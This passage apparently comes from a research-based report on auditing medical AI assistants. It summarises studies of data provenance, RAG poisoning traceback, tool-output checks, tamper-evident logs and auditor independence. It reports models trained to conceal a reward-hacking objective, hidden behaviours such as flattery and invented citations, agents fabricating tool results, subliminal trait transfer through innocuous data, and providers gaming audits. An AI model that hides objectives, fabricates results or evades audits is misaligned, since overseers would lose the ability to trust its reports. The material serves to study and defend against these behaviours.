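Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its average loss over n documents, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Let g_d be the gradient of document d's loss, which shows how that loss responds to small changes in the weights. Let g_a be the gradient of the answer's loss, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature.

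At the minimum, the gradients of all the documents cancel out. Removing document d upsets this balance by g_d/n, and the weights must shift by some amount Δθ to restore it:

HΔθ = g_d/n, so Δθ = H⁻¹g_d/n

The loss on the answer then changes by approximately

g_aᵀΔθ = g_aᵀH⁻¹g_d/n

If this is positive, the answer would be less likely without the document, so the document supported it.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the approximation works. Suppose it learns a daily dose from ten documents by minimising the average of ½(θ − z)², where z is the dose in each document. Nine documents give 1 g and an altered one gives 11 g, so the model learns the average, 2 g. The altered document's gradient is 2 − 11 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated shift from removing it is −9/10 = −0.9. That gives a dose of 1.1 g, while retraining without the document would give 1 g.

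Language models are much harder to audit this way. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. Training also rarely stops exactly at a minimum. If 250 documents make the same false claim, removing any one may change almost nothing, so each can look harmless unless the auditor considers them as a group. The auditor also needs both the weights and the training data.

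### Provenance tests that need only the model

Some tests for identifying training data use only the model itself. Membership inference is a way to judge whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show how this can fail. They trained a model on paraphrases of real conversations between patients and doctors. On a test where a lower score is supposed to indicate training data, the real conversations scored 0.411, while artificial ones the model had never seen scored 0.115. The test pointed to the wrong dataset, probably because the artificial conversations were simpler and easier to predict.

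Huang and colleagues propose comparing whole collections of text instead. They have the model generate a large sample of text with minimal prompting and measure how closely it resembles a known dataset in meaning and word choice. They then test whether the resemblance is too strong for a model that never used the data. In their medical and legal experiments, the method still worked after paraphrasing and when the trainer had passed the knowledge through a second model.

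The method is meant for data owners who suspect that someone has used their data without permission. A hospital could use it to check whether a supplier had trained its model on a known collection of fabricated case reports. It couldn't find an unknown false article, because the auditor needs a sample of the data to compare, and one article would hardly affect the overall resemblance.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for unknown planted content by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts it to particular tasks. They give both versions the same prompts from 141 kinds of task. At each position in the response, they compare the two sets of probabilities for the next token, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

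D = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and D is zero when p and q are identical. The method picks the three kinds of task with the largest average divergence. It then raises an alarm if a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to one of these kinds of task but in none of the original model's.

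Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, most of which repeated a planted name, phrase or type of item on one kind of task. Detection correlated strongly with how well the poisoning had worked, and clean models produced few false alarms. Access to the models' internal activity didn't help find the affected task.

The method suits a hospital whose supplier has adapted a public model, because the hospital can compare the adapted model with the original. It can't detect a falsehood the original had already learned, since both versions would repeat it. The 60% threshold would also miss an altered fact that affects only a few answers within a task.

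Tests of the model can catch some tampering that a perfect audit of the training data would miss. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The attack added no false documents to the original training data, so an audit of that data would not reveal it.

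### Auditing games

An auditing game tests auditors by having them look for a fault that another team has trained into a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by exploiting flaws in its grading, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Auditors can therefore find a concealed objective, but one game with four teams is too little evidence to tell how much access to the training data helps.

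AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. The models don't readily admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Some of the results were:

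| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many prepared openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools need only black-box access, and they beat every tool that used the model's internals. A second AI model wrote their many prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

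This result doesn't settle the dispute about training data, because the agent couldn't search that data in any of the 13 set-ups. AuditBench compares black-box with white-box access but doesn't test what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

The best tool also worked partly by making models reveal what they had trained on. Having a model continue unfinished texts worked best when the model had learned its behaviour from written documents, exposing the behaviour in more than 80% of those runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When asked to write the user's side of a chat, it produced users who said they worked there, which led the agent to identify the behaviour. An auditor without the training data can sometimes recover a useful sample of it this way.

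The tools were much less effective on models that had learned from example conversations and had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most of the behaviours were also general habits, which are easier to notice than a single wrong dose.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found in a small comparison that an AI reviewer reading samples of the training set identified planted examples whose effects black-box audits had missed.

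### Data that looks harmless

Reviewing the training set works only if the harmful examples look suspicious. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which they don't, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
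2. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often after training. A person could read all 10,000 lists without finding anything about cats, because they contain no words. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students copy fine details of their teachers' internal activity rather than broader meaning, which would explain why a reviewer looking for meaning finds nothing.

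The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was of intermediate size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student with a preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Models from the Qwen and Gemma families showed the effect, but Llama 3.1 didn't.

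Subliminal learning may not be limited to one training method. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning procedure isn't public. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports it in models that had shown no sign of it under the usual procedure, after a change in how the student models were trained. These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or colour, so they are weak evidence that a list of numbers could teach a model a false drug dose.

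Computers can find patterns in such data that readers can't. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* introduces SALVE, a method that examines a dataset and recovers a readable instruction resembling the one the teacher received. The auditor doesn't need to know the trait in advance. Preventing the student from learning the trait is harder, because existing methods require knowing what it is, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones, so testing for one known preference may not be enough.

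An auditor needs a method like SALVE to learn about the cats from the number lists alone. With a record of which model wrote the lists and what instructions it was given, the auditor can read about the cats in the first line.

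## Auditing retrieved documents and tool outputs

Evidence that reaches the assistant when someone asks a question is much easier to audit than training data. The hospital can log every passage the search returns and every value the tools supply. But the log doesn't show which items the assistant relied on or whether they were correct.

### Retrieved, cited and used

Suppose an assistant retrieves five passages about cefepime, cites two of them and gives a dose. The two it cited may not be the ones that determined the dose. A model can answer from memory and then cite whichever passage seems to fit.

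Changing the evidence, as in the tests described earlier, can also show what a single answer depended on. If removing a passage changes the dose in the answer, the answer depended on that passage. If the dose stays the same, another passage may give it too, or the model may have learned it in training. Replacing the dose in every passage, say 1 g with 3 g, gives a clearer result. The model is following the passages if it now answers 3 g and relying on its training if it still answers 1 g.

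In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by replacement. They chose a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages, and discarded cases where the new answer contained both values or neither. The share of answers that kept the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this share tended to rise with model size and reached 13.3% for the largest model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for answers that followed the passages.

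If a dose comes from the model's memory, correcting the cited guideline won't correct the dose. The pharmacists would have no reason to suspect this as long as the guideline and the model's memory agree.

The usual automatic check on citations uses a second program to test whether a passage supports the claim. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, this check couldn't tell answers from memory apart from the rest, with an AUROC statistically indistinguishable from 0.5 for every model. They argue that this failure is inevitable because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their data suggest that the checking program was also at fault because it missed changed numbers. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the altered value in the cited passage, yet the program gave them a higher average support score (0.329) than answers that followed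 the passages (0.214).

Removing passages one at a time did only slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67. The best signal came from comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this mostly measures whether the model could produce the answer without the passages, and a model that could may still take it from them.

The rates depend on how far the experimenters moved the dates. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers that kept the original value was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years out, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The source of the original answer can't depend on a false date that the experimenters chose later. So some of the answers that the model kept had probably come from the passages originally, and it used its memory only when the new date looked absurd. In about a quarter of cases,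 the largest Qwen model gave both dates and said that the source seemed wrong. A hospital would want its assistant to flag an altered dose in the same way.

Models can also use the wrong document when they have the right one. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports on a test by the AI company Seekr, which put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two models:

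| Documents supplied | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The drop from the first row to the second is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, so its size is uncertain. The much larger drop in the last row, which counts only the questions the models answered, came mostly from searches that selected the wrong statement. Successive editions of a dosing guideline also resemble each other, so a search could return the wrong one. The pharmacists should therefore first check the log to see whether the search returned the right edition, which is easier than working out how the model used it.

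### ProvenAI

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that measures three layers of evidence separately:

1. **Answer correctness.** The answer matches the reference answer.
2. **Citation fidelity.** The cited documents are the ones that the dataset lists as containing the necessary facts.
3. **Influence.** Removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

In a test of the first two layers, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one document. Its citation score averaged 71.6%, so it often cited the right documents but still gave an answer that was marked wrong. The 18-point gap is hard to interpret because the citation score gives partial credit and the answer score doesn't. Simple text matching may also have rejected correct answers with unexpected wording.

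To measure influence, ProvenAI generates a new answer without the document. Let Δa be the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two answers, and Δc the corresponding share for the citations. The influence score is

φ = 0.8Δa + 0.2Δc

ProvenAI then labels each document according to its score and whether the model cited it:

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
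| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In the one example Faizan and Alharthi report in detail, the model correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the right two documents. ProvenAI labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It also labelled seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

The labels are unreliable here. The threshold for high influence is the median score for the question, unless that falls below a fixed minimum, so about half the documents count as influential by design. The average score in this example was 0.97 out of 1. With ten documents, that means none scored below about 0.65, so removing even the "hallucinated" citation changed a large part of the output. The score is also based on words regardless of their meaning, so changing "yes" to "both were American" would count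 as a complete change of answer.

Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence across the full set of questions, because testing ten documents takes eleven runs per question. They do prove when a high score reflects a real change in the model's probabilities. The model must always choose the most probable next word, and must be nearly certain of each choice:

1. Suppose the model gives every chosen word a probability of at least 1 − ε until the two answers diverge.
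2. If removing a document makes the model choose a different word, that word must now be at least as probable as the original one. The original word's probability can then be at most ½.
3. Its probability has therefore fallen by at least ½ − ε. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts this into a KL divergence of at least 2(½ − ε)² between the two sets of probabilities.

With ε = 0.1, the original word's probability must have fallen by at least 0.4. But if the model was initially almost undecided, a tiny shift could have changed the wording.

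A low score doesn't show that a document had no influence, even when the model is nearly certain. Removing the document might reduce the probability of the chosen word from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer. The answer part of the score would then be zero, although the document accounted for a third of the model's confidence in that word. An auditor checking calibration should therefore compare both the assistant's answers and its confidence with and without each document.

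### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Once someone has reported a wrong dose, an auditor can look for the documents responsible without testing the whole library. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics for this. It works as follows:

1. Take the reported question and wrong answer, and retrieve the five documents closest to the question.
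2. Ask a language model whether each document encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside the documents for which it says yes, and retrieve replacements.
4. Repeat until five documents have passed.

The researchers tried three attacks on three public question sets, each time planting five false texts per question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones.

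Removing the flagged texts stopped most of the planted answers from appearing, but only 40% to 84% of the new answers were correct. Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100% when the researchers also added a text containing the right answer and told the model to give it priority. Tracing therefore reduces the work of repair, but someone still has to supply the right answer from a trustworthy source.

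A later system by an overlapping team, RAGOrigin, takes a different approach. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe three steps:

1. **Narrow the search.** Rank the library by similarity to the question and divide it into blocks of five documents. Have the model answer from one block at a time, and stop when half the blocks tested so far fail to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first block reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search ends after ten documents.
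2. **Score each document.** Measure its similarity to the question, how well it helps a language model predict the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. Put the three measures on a common scale and average them.
3. **Separate the suspects.** Sort the documents into two groups by score, and treat the group with the higher average as poisoned.

The team compared RAGOrigin with RAGForensics and two general attribution tools, ContextCite and AttriBoT. The results below are for questions from Google searches, under one attack that planted false answers and one that made the system refuse to answer:

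| Method | False answers: missed | False answers: false alarms | Refusals: missed | Refusals: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGForensics | 0% | 5% | 79% | 2% |
| ContextCite | 33% | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| AttriBoT | 37% | 32% | 47% | 47% |

RAGForensics worked well on planted false answers, which are closer to a wrong dose, but failed on refusals because the planted texts contained instructions that misled the model reviewing them. Across all five question sets in the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. Tracing one error took about two seconds on a server with eight specialised processors and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the outside model.

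Both systems look for documents that lead to the reported answer, so they should also find a legitimate guideline that has gone out of date. But they can't distinguish a planted page from an outdated one, so a pharmacist would have to decide whether to delete, correct or restrict the page. The main tests used five planted texts per question, enough to fill every place in the search results. A single altered page among several correct ones may be harder to find.

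RAGOrigin's last step always produces two groups, so it can flag documents as suspect even when none is at fault. Zhang, Xin and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from training. This check correctly identified 97% of the errors that had occurred without an attack. It wouldn't detect the problem in Seekr's test, where the model misused a sound document.

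Tracing begins with a report from somebody who has noticed the error. If staff notice and report one wrong dose in 50, the first report will come, on average, with the fiftieth wrong dose. An attacker could also report a correct answer as wrong, and the tracing system would then flag the sound documents behind it for removal. Zhang, Xin and colleagues recommend human review for this reason. The reviewer needs to check the reported answer as well as the flagged documents.

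### Faulty tools that agents don't notice

Errors in tool outputs can be harder to spot than a strange document. A laboratory system may return the wrong patient's result, yesterday's result or an incomplete list, and someone may have altered the response on its way to the assistant. If the response has the expected format, nothing in it signals an error.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often AI agents notice. Six models, including two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, carried out 24 tasks in simulated systems for work such as travel booking and share trading. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Some calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others returned a plausible but false result, for example a number that was 20% to 60% too high or too low. Another model then judged whether the agent had treated the response as a problem:

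| Tool response | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| No injected fault | 26.8% |

The false-alarm rate in the last row affects how to interpret the row above it. If agents are just as likely to raise a false alarm when a value is wrong, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.268 ≈ 0.59. This correction is rough because the simulated systems sometimes produced real problems of their own.

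Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models without reasoning, although they were more likely to change their plan afterwards. Instructing models to check every tool result made no clear difference to detection. The models tested are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

An agent may also invent a result when a tool returns too little. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents confidently fabricated results in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, and in up to 38% when the tool returned partial data. When a tool refused outright, for example by denying permission, agents tended to report the failure honestly. Agents fabricated results when they accepted the faulty data on first reading it. Adding a second model to check the tool outputs and tell the agent what to correct reduced fabrication.

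*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure state the agent could report, cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. This is consistent with Kraishan's result, because giving an agent an honest way to report a missing value is easier than getting it to recognise a false value that looks normal.

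Retrying a request fixes some tool faults but not others. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but it still handled only three or four of ten stale-data faults correctly. If a system holds an outdated creatinine result, a second request will usually return the same result.

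### Checks on tool outputs

Since agents miss so many plausible errors, ordinary software should check tool outputs before the model uses them. For the hospital assistant, the main checks would be:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range and unit test | A creatinine of 265 labelled mg/dL that is really in µmol/L | 1.5 mg/dL instead of 3.0 |
| Comparison with the request | Yesterday's result when the assistant asked for today's | A false value with the right name and date |
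| Query with a known answer | A calculator that uses the wrong formula | A fault that affects only some patients |
| Second independent tool | A fault in either tool alone | An error in a source that both tools use |
| Replay from logs | The response that led to the wrong dose | Whether that response was true |

Range tests take little effort and catch some of the most dangerous mistakes, such as confused units. A result of 265 µmol/L is about 3.0 mg/dL, so confusing the two units would produce an error of nearly 90-fold. But a range test would miss an outdated result if the old and new values were both believable, as 1.5 and 3.0 mg/dL are. Only the date would show that the 1.5 is from yesterday.

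*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, a system that compares responses with requests. In tests on responses that looked successful but didn't answer the request, an unprotected agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Asking the agent to inspect each result, attaching warnings to suspicious results, or having another model judge the results left the rate close to that.

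A judge that also saw the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of sound ones. If one run in 100 were faulty, there would be about 17 false alarms for each fault found. SilentGuard instead takes the decision away from the model and has the software that runs the tool calls test each result, checking a failed one once more. SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding an answer, so the user still has to find the correct value elsewhere.

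The pharmacists could test the calculator on an invented patient for whom they already know the correct answer. Under the common Cockcroft–Gault formula, a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a steady creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL should have an estimated kidney function of 27 mL/min. A different result would show that the calculator is faulty, though a single query would probably miss a fault that appears in only 1% of calls.

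A second tool helps only if its errors are independent of the first tool's. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes experiments in which a tool might attach a plausible sales figure to the wrong store while the original table remained correct. An agent could recover by reading the table but not by asking the same tool again, so the number of checks an agent makes is a poor measure of its care.

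An agent can also misunderstand what a check covers. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool for verifying wellness records and concluded that the timestamps were "in full alignment". The actual problem was the physical plausibility of the recorded locations, which the tool didn't test. A label such as "verified" should therefore state exactly what the tool compared.

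Replay tests tool outputs in the same way that removing or replacing a passage tests retrieved documents. AgentCheck records the tool responses from a normal run, then reruns the agent with one response altered. It reuses the recorded responses as long as the agent makes the same calls, and contacts the real tools once the calls differ. After a wrong cefepime dose, the pharmacists could replay the case with today's creatinine in place of the logged value. If the assistant then gives the right dose, the old value probably caused the error, but they should repeat the test because answers can vary by chance. In Kraishan's study, two runs of the same task without an injected fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

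These checks can also improve the assistant's confidence figures. Suppose 1% of creatinine values are stale, and the assistant is right 95% of the time with a current value and 10% of the time with a stale one. A date check flags 90% of stale values and, because of clerical errors, 2% of current ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 that used stale values and 198 that used current ones. About 68% of the flagged answers will be right, compared with 95% of the others. The assistant should state a confidence of about 0.68 when the check flags a value. Without the check, it would have no reason to give those 288 answers a different confidence from the rest.

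### Tamper-evident records

Tracing and replay both depend on logs, which someone might alter after a serious error. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a simple version that records source documents, searches, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human approvals. Each entry links to the earlier entries it depends on, so a reviewer can start with a dose and work back to the documents and values behind it.

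The protection comes from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing even one character gives a completely different fingerprint. The hash of entry i covers the entry's content, its position and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

If someone changes a creatinine value in entry 40, the entry's stored hash no longer matches its content. Recomputing the hash doesn't hide the change, because entry 41 contains the old hash. The log can also store a document's hash instead of its text, which protects confidential material. The hospital must then keep the document elsewhere, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

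Nakrani made 2,000 random alterations to test logs, divided equally among edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order. The program detected all of them, as the mathematics implies it should. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds, so the program adds negligible computation compared with running a language model.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry undetected by recomputing every hash after it. In a basic hash chain, deleting the latest entries also goes undetected, because the shorter chain still passes the check. The hospital can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, which later compares it with the log. Nakrani leaves this feature to future work.

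A digital signature adds evidence of who issued a record. If the laboratory system signs each response, a result that the assistant invents and attributes to the laboratory will fail the signature check. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) mentions an existing method that uses signed receipts to detect references to tool results that don't exist. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes a signed receipt for every important answer, which would link the answer to its evidence and the rules it passed. The design is untested, and its predicted reduction in confident errors is only a target.

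Hashes and signatures don't show that the recorded evidence is true. In the bixonimania case, for example, an authentic paper contained a false claim. If the laboratory system sent yesterday's creatinine, even a perfect log will only confirm that the assistant received 1.5 mg/dL. To find the error, someone must compare that entry with the patient's actual results. The log makes this comparison possible months later, and if it also records each answer's confidence, the pharmacists can calculate calibration separately for answers that used current and outdated values.

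## Who can audit, with what access and at what cost

The hospital can check its own library and logs, but its supplier decides who sees the training data and the model. Defenders of output-only assessment can therefore accept that a pipeline audit might find more but object that outsiders will rarely get the access it needs. They can also argue that the same effort would be better used to mark more answers. The strength of these objections depends on how much access adds to an audit and whether extra testing can make up for a lack of access.

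### What access, questions and computing power add

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off on three audit tasks. Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit from whatever it can see of the audited model. They varied three resources:

- **Access.** The probe first sees only the model's answers, then also the probabilities behind them, then the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), starting with the layer nearest the output.
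- **Data.** This is the number of questions the auditor can put to the model, or the number of its replies the auditor can study.
- **Computing power.** This is the number of parameters in the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times and looked for ones that gave equally good audits. If a few questions with deep access work as well as many without it, the auditor can trade one for the other.

In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Increasing the number of questions from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the model's outputs. Calibration error is also based on averages of outputs and outcomes, so more marked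 answers would probably help measure it more than access to the internals would, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test this.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response to a question with its response to a similar one, which the model had answered the opposite way with about the same certainty. A probe given only the answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of questions. On average, access to the probabilities added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Using more than about 100 questions per model brought little further benefit.

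The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average AUROCs were:

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for having no access to hidden layers, and did so completely for the Mistral model. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

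These probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more transcripts tended to make the probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse at detecting these other lies, probably because they had learned details specific to the first kind. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar fault may therefore gain much less from access than the table suggests.

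### The unmeasured value of access to evidence

Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to training data or logs, leaving that to future work. So no one has yet measured how many marked answers would make up for a lack of access to the evidence, which is the trade-off most relevant to calibration.

The earlier example of one altered drug page gives a rough idea of the work involved. Finding the fault took about 2,100 marked answers when testing overall accuracy, or 300 when testing drug by drug. A log showing which page someone had edited would reduce that to three. If marking an answer takes three minutes, the three methods take 105 hours, 15 hours and nine minutes. Most of the reduction therefore comes from better-designed output testing. The log helps only if it covers the source of the fault, so it wouldn't help with an error from the supplier's training data.

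In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe a fault that users missed but that logs and source code revealed. They built a companion chatbot called Lita, which nine colleagues used for about a month. Lita was supposed to reinforce its memories when it made similar observations again. Two of its three memory layers had never done so, because the program compared entries by splitting them at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. The layer that recorded users' patterns had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Yet users rated the chatbot's memory at or above the midpoint of the scale.

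User ratings are a weak test of outputs, however. A tester who repeated the same facts over several weeks and scored what Lita remembered might have found the fault too. The audit also required logs and source code, which users don't have.

### How providers can distort an audit

An audit can mislead if the provider knows what the auditor will check. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which made the problem look smaller without the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

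A provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor compares how often a system answers yes to questions about two groups. Let d be the true gap between the rates, ε the largest gap allowed and n the number of questions about the smaller group. Changing one answer can narrow the gap by at most 1/n, so the provider must change at least (d − ε)n answers. With 400 questions split equally between the groups and a gap 0.01 above the limit, the minimum is 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

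Calibration scores are similarly easy to manipulate. Suppose 40 of the 50 answers that an assistant gives at 0.9 confidence are right. Its supplier could make the group perfectly calibrated by correcting five of the wrong answers. If the supplier doesn't know the right answers, it could instead lower the confidence to 0.8 during the audit and raise it again afterwards.

One defence is to include check questions whose usual answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking them earlier as an ordinary customer. Suppose the provider alters m of n answers, and there are k check questions, each with probability q of going unrecognised. The chance of catching an altered answer is

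1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If the provider alters 2 of 400 answers, 50 check questions with q = 0.8 have only an 18% chance of catching it. Tampering is harder to prove with chatbots because their answers can vary from run to run anyway.

Godinot and colleagues propose also hiding which answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to those answers.
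3. The auditor retrieves a random subset by private information retrieval, a technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones.

The provider knows that an audit is taking place but can't concentrate its changes on the questions that count. Each retrieval took between 1 millisecond and 3.6 seconds, depending on the database's size. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider trying to hide half of its unfairness. With 50 check questions, this chance rose from 67.9% to 90.0% in the best case, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst, where the smaller group made up about 8% of the questions.

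The size of these gains depends on the test's assumptions, and a more lenient or stricter limit could have changed it. The provider needed a safety margin because it couldn't predict which questions the auditor would draw. In all seven cases, the reported number of changes is about what would be needed to remove the whole gap instead of half of it.

The method also wouldn't stop a supplier from installing a clean library for the whole audit and restoring the old one afterward. Comparing the audit answers with those given to ordinary customers could expose this, but only if the check questions covered the affected drugs.

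### Grading an auditor's independence

Access to documents and logs doesn't remove the risk of manipulation, since the provider often writes them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading every audit on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What any AI auditor shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
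|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, before it commits to the records |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No component that learned from data | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

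The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited model to review that model's own account of its work, the audit gets a grade of 0.

The middle column matters because reviewers that share a model tend to miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. The probability that both miss it is

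p² + ρp(1 − p)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are this correlated, both would miss 4.9% of faults, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The second reviewer would catch about half of the faults the first missed, instead of 90%. The judges in that study rated text, so auditors' errors may be more or less correlated.

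Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different audits would perform. An outside firm using the same model family as the audited system would find and report 8.9% of the hardest kinds of fault, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team using different technology and more secure records would find and report 51.6%. These figures are based on assumed values, not measurements of real auditors, but they illustrate why hiring an outside firm may not be enough.

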